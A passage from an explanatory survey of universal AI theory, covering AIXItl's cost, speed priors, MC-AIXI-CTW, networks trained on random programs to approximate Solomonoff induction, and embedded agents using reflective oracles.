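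AIXItl takes on the order of t·2^l steps per action, in addition to the initial search for proofs. With l = 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters) and t = 1,000,000, one action takes about 10^36 steps, or about 40 billion years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If the computation available to AIXItl grew that fast, l could increase by two bits a year.

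### Charging for time

AIXItl ignores a program that needs t + 1 steps, but gives no preference to a fast program over one that needs exactly t. Levin's time-penalized complexity charges for time gradually:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log(running time of p) },

where the minimum is over all programs p that output x. Schmidhuber's variant of compression progress uses the same sum. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once a search has found a program with a total of c bits, any better program must be shorter than c bits and finish in fewer than 2^c steps, so only finitely many possibilities remain.

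A speed prior turns this penalty into probabilities. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) analyze the speed prior that Schmidhuber introduced in 2002 and propose another based directly on Kt. In the table, L is the length of a program, t is the time the program takes to write the string, and n is the number of symbols to predict. A source is polynomial-time if a program can calculate its probabilities, up to a constant factor, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

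| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Kt speed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | about 2^(−2L)/t | 2^(−L)/t |
| Errors on a polynomial-time sequence without noise | order of log n | order of log n |
| Extra loss on a noisy polynomial-time source | no useful bound known | at most order of √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior | exponential | doubly exponential |
| The same, along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

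Solomonoff induction makes a limited number of errors on a computable sequence of any length. With a speed prior, the bound on errors grows slowly as the sequence gets longer. If a program takes n³ steps to write n symbols, the Kt prior adds 3 log n bits to the program's length to account for its running time, which is about 60 bits for a million symbols and 90 for a billion. But if the program takes 2^n steps, the prior adds n bits, as many as it takes to store the symbols literally, so the program has no advantage over a plain copy of the data.

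The two priors differ on noisy sequences. A program for such a sequence has to include a code for the random outcomes, so its length grows with the data. The Kt prior penalizes that length once, as Solomonoff's prior does, while Schmidhuber's penalizes it twice. For Schmidhuber's prior, the proof therefore gives only a bound that grows in proportion to n, and Filan and colleagues suspect that this prior does fail on noisy sources.

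Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, Putnam's diagonal sequence against it would also be computable in polynomial time, so the prior would have to learn a sequence constructed to defeat its predictions. Volodya Vovk's older method runs in polynomial time, but its user has to fix a time limit in advance, and the method cannot learn sources that need more time than that.

### Context trees and sampled futures

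*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical agent derived directly from AIXI. The paper separates AIXI's equation into learning (the mixture over programs) and planning (the alternation of maxima and averages over futures). The agent replaces each part with a fast substitute.

It learns using context-tree weighting, a compression method from the 1990s. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, and the number of bits it uses can depend on their values. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that was a 1, but the last three if it was a 0. At the end of each branch, the tree counts the 0s and 1s that followed that context. After *a* 0s and *b* 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) of being a 1.

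The method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. At each context shorter than D, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back, so larger trees tend to start with smaller weights, as longer programs do in AIXI. There are 458,330 trees of depth up to 5, but because they share contexts, the method updates only the six contexts that match the recent past after each new bit.

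When D = 1, there are only two trees, one that uses no past bits and one that uses the last bit. Each starts with a weight of one half. If the data are a 0 followed by 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the first tree gives those last eight bits a probability of about 0.001, and the second gives them about 0.075. The second tree's weight therefore rises to nearly 99 percent.

Context trees can't express most computable patterns, such as the binary digits of π. Veness and colleagues prove a bound that makes the loss explicit. For any model ρ in the mixture with starting weight w, the mixture's total expected squared error is at most

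ln(1/w) + D(μ‖ρ),

where D(μ‖ρ) is the expected excess log loss of ρ over the true environment μ, in natural units. AIXI's mixture contains every computable μ, so the last term can be zero. With context trees it may keep growing for as long as the agent runs.

Exact planning is also too slow. With two actions and 16 possible percepts, there are about 10^15 futures over ten steps. MC-AIXI-CTW samples them instead. At each point in a simulated future, it scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus for being rarely tried, takes the action with the highest score, and draws the next percept from its model. As the number of samples grows, the averages converge to the exact values. The agent also updates its model within each simulated future, so the search can favour an action that brings little immediate reward but useful information.

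The test problems were small mazes and games, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent perceives only part of its surroundings. The agent started each one without knowing the rules, and came close to the best possible average reward in the smaller ones. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

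These results are now mainly of historical interest. *AIXIjs* later used the same kind of search to compare agents in its maze. Researchers working on the learning half turned to neural networks.

### Networks trained on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that M is impossible to compute but easy to sample by feeding random bits to the reference machine. A network trained to predict many such samples has the lowest average log loss when its predictions match M's, so in principle training moves it toward Solomonoff induction. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and the trained network then adapts to each new sequence while processing it.

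Some programs run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limit the number of steps, the length of the program and the length of the output. Raising all three limits recovers M. The convergence proof also assumes that the network can represent the right predictions and that training finds them, which they call unrealistic.

Most random programs produce little of interest. Choosing the instructions with unequal probabilities increased the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the resulting prior is still universal, because it equals the universal prior of some other reference machine. Choosing the training programs therefore amounts to choosing a reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner that treats this choice as uncertain too and averages over universal priors, but this learner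 is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained some networks on sequences from random context trees of depth up to 24. Context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor for these sequences, so the networks could be compared with a known optimum. No comparable test exists for general programs, because calculating the optimal predictions is infeasible. The largest networks matched context-tree weighting on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time, still did well, but transformers had difficulty. Some of what large transformers learned from random programs also transferred to other tasks.

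*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much a small training error matters. If a network's average log loss over whole sequences is η bits above the minimum, its extra squared error is at most of the order of η when averaged over environments with the weights used in training. In a single environment μ, the extra squared error can be as large as about η × 2^K(μ).

Their proof damages a good predictor in a way that barely raises its average training loss. If the opening of a sequence has a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, under the ideal mixture, then replacing the next N predictions with fifty-fifty guesses adds at most N × 2^(−20) bits to the average loss. With η = 0.01, up to 10,485 predictions can be replaced. About half of those guesses will be wrong, whereas the earlier bound allows the ideal predictor about 28 mistakes for a 20-bit program.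 Nothing shows that real training produces such damage, but a low average loss doesn't rule it out.

Li and Teng also consider a test in which no environment has more than C times its training weight. The error is then at most on the order of log C + Cη, which is a reason to deliberately include rare but important kinds of data in training.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a second network, the generator, chooses the programs used to train the learner. Both networks start from random parameters. In each round, the generator writes programs in a minimal universal language, a computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict their output bytes. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator to write programs that help the learner progress.

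Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator by measuring the direction in which a program's output would change the learner's parameters and comparing it with the change since the midpoint of training so far. Noise pushes the parameters in no consistent direction, and output that the learner has mastered hardly changes them, so both should receive little reward. They chose this reward after trying several others on a small scale. Rewarding output that is hard to predict would have led the generator into the noise trap, because a program can always add random bytes.

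They tested the learner on text, images, audio, music, computer code and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its loss on each fell with computation C roughly as E + A × C^(−b), where E is the level the loss approaches. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times the computation removed about a quarter of the remaining distance to E. Published values of b for networks trained directly on text are between 0.048 and 0.099, so the same increase removes 10 to 20 percent. The exponent describes only how quickly the loss approaches E, and E is higher for a learner that has never seen any facts about the world, so the larger exponent doesn't mean that self-play predicts text better.

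Learners trained on programs drawn from a fixed prior over the same programs, with shorter ones more likely, improved much more slowly than those trained through self-play. Among 164 million programs drawn from the prior, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences but no geometric or Fibonacci ones, while the self-play generator had produced both by round 512. Universality guarantees that every pattern will appear eventually, but that guarantee was of little practical use at this scale.

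After reading enough examples, the self-play learner could also reverse strings and look up stored associations with almost perfect accuracy, without further training. However, networks trained on artificial grammars predicted text and code better than it did. Cowsik and colleagues then trained the learner on real audio. It converged after 320 million tokens, not counting self-play, while a network that started from scratch needed 496 million. The final difference in loss was small.

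All these networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues used real text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate. The bounds for Solomonoff induction also don't apply to this method, because the generator keeps changing, which leaves no fixed prior whose predictions the learner approaches.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite what they call preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *From AGI to ASI* goes further and treats universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. Li and Teng's result limits what a rough approximation guarantees. Leike and Hutter showed that the endpoint depends on the reference machine.

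### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI assigns probabilities to percepts but not to its own actions, which enter the environment from outside. This causes a problem when the environment contains another AIXI. AIXI is incomputable, so such an environment is not among its hypotheses, and the guarantees about its predictions no longer apply. AIXItl has a similar problem, because no program limited to t steps can carry out the t·2^l steps that another AIXItl needs for one action.

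*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces environments with universes, which are hypotheses that predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs on both, so it learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else. Its own actions can therefore be evidence about what others will do.

For this to work, the true universe, including all its agents, has to be among the hypotheses. The framework uses a reflective oracle for this, an imaginary device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the program itself calls the oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability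 equals the threshold. In this case it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The oracle is not a working algorithm, so these agents are also an ideal.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how predicting oneself can change behavior. Suppose two players each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and the other player 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always does better by defecting. Now suppose the agent believes that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability s. Cooperating is then worth 3s, and defecting is worth

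s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s.

Cooperating is better if s exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent. For an exact copy, s is 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. Causal decision theorists reject it because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice.

The prior itself favors such beliefs. If the shortest program for a policy has 10,000 bits, the description of a universe with two copies of that policy needs to include the program only once, plus a short instruction to copy it. Describing two unrelated policies of the same complexity takes about 20,000 bits, so each universe containing such a pair starts with far less weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a complexity-weighted prior, the agent's policy and its environment always have positive mutual information.

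In this framework, interacting agents of this kind also provably come to play a subjective equilibrium, in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions nobody takes, so the result does not guarantee that two such agents will cooperate.
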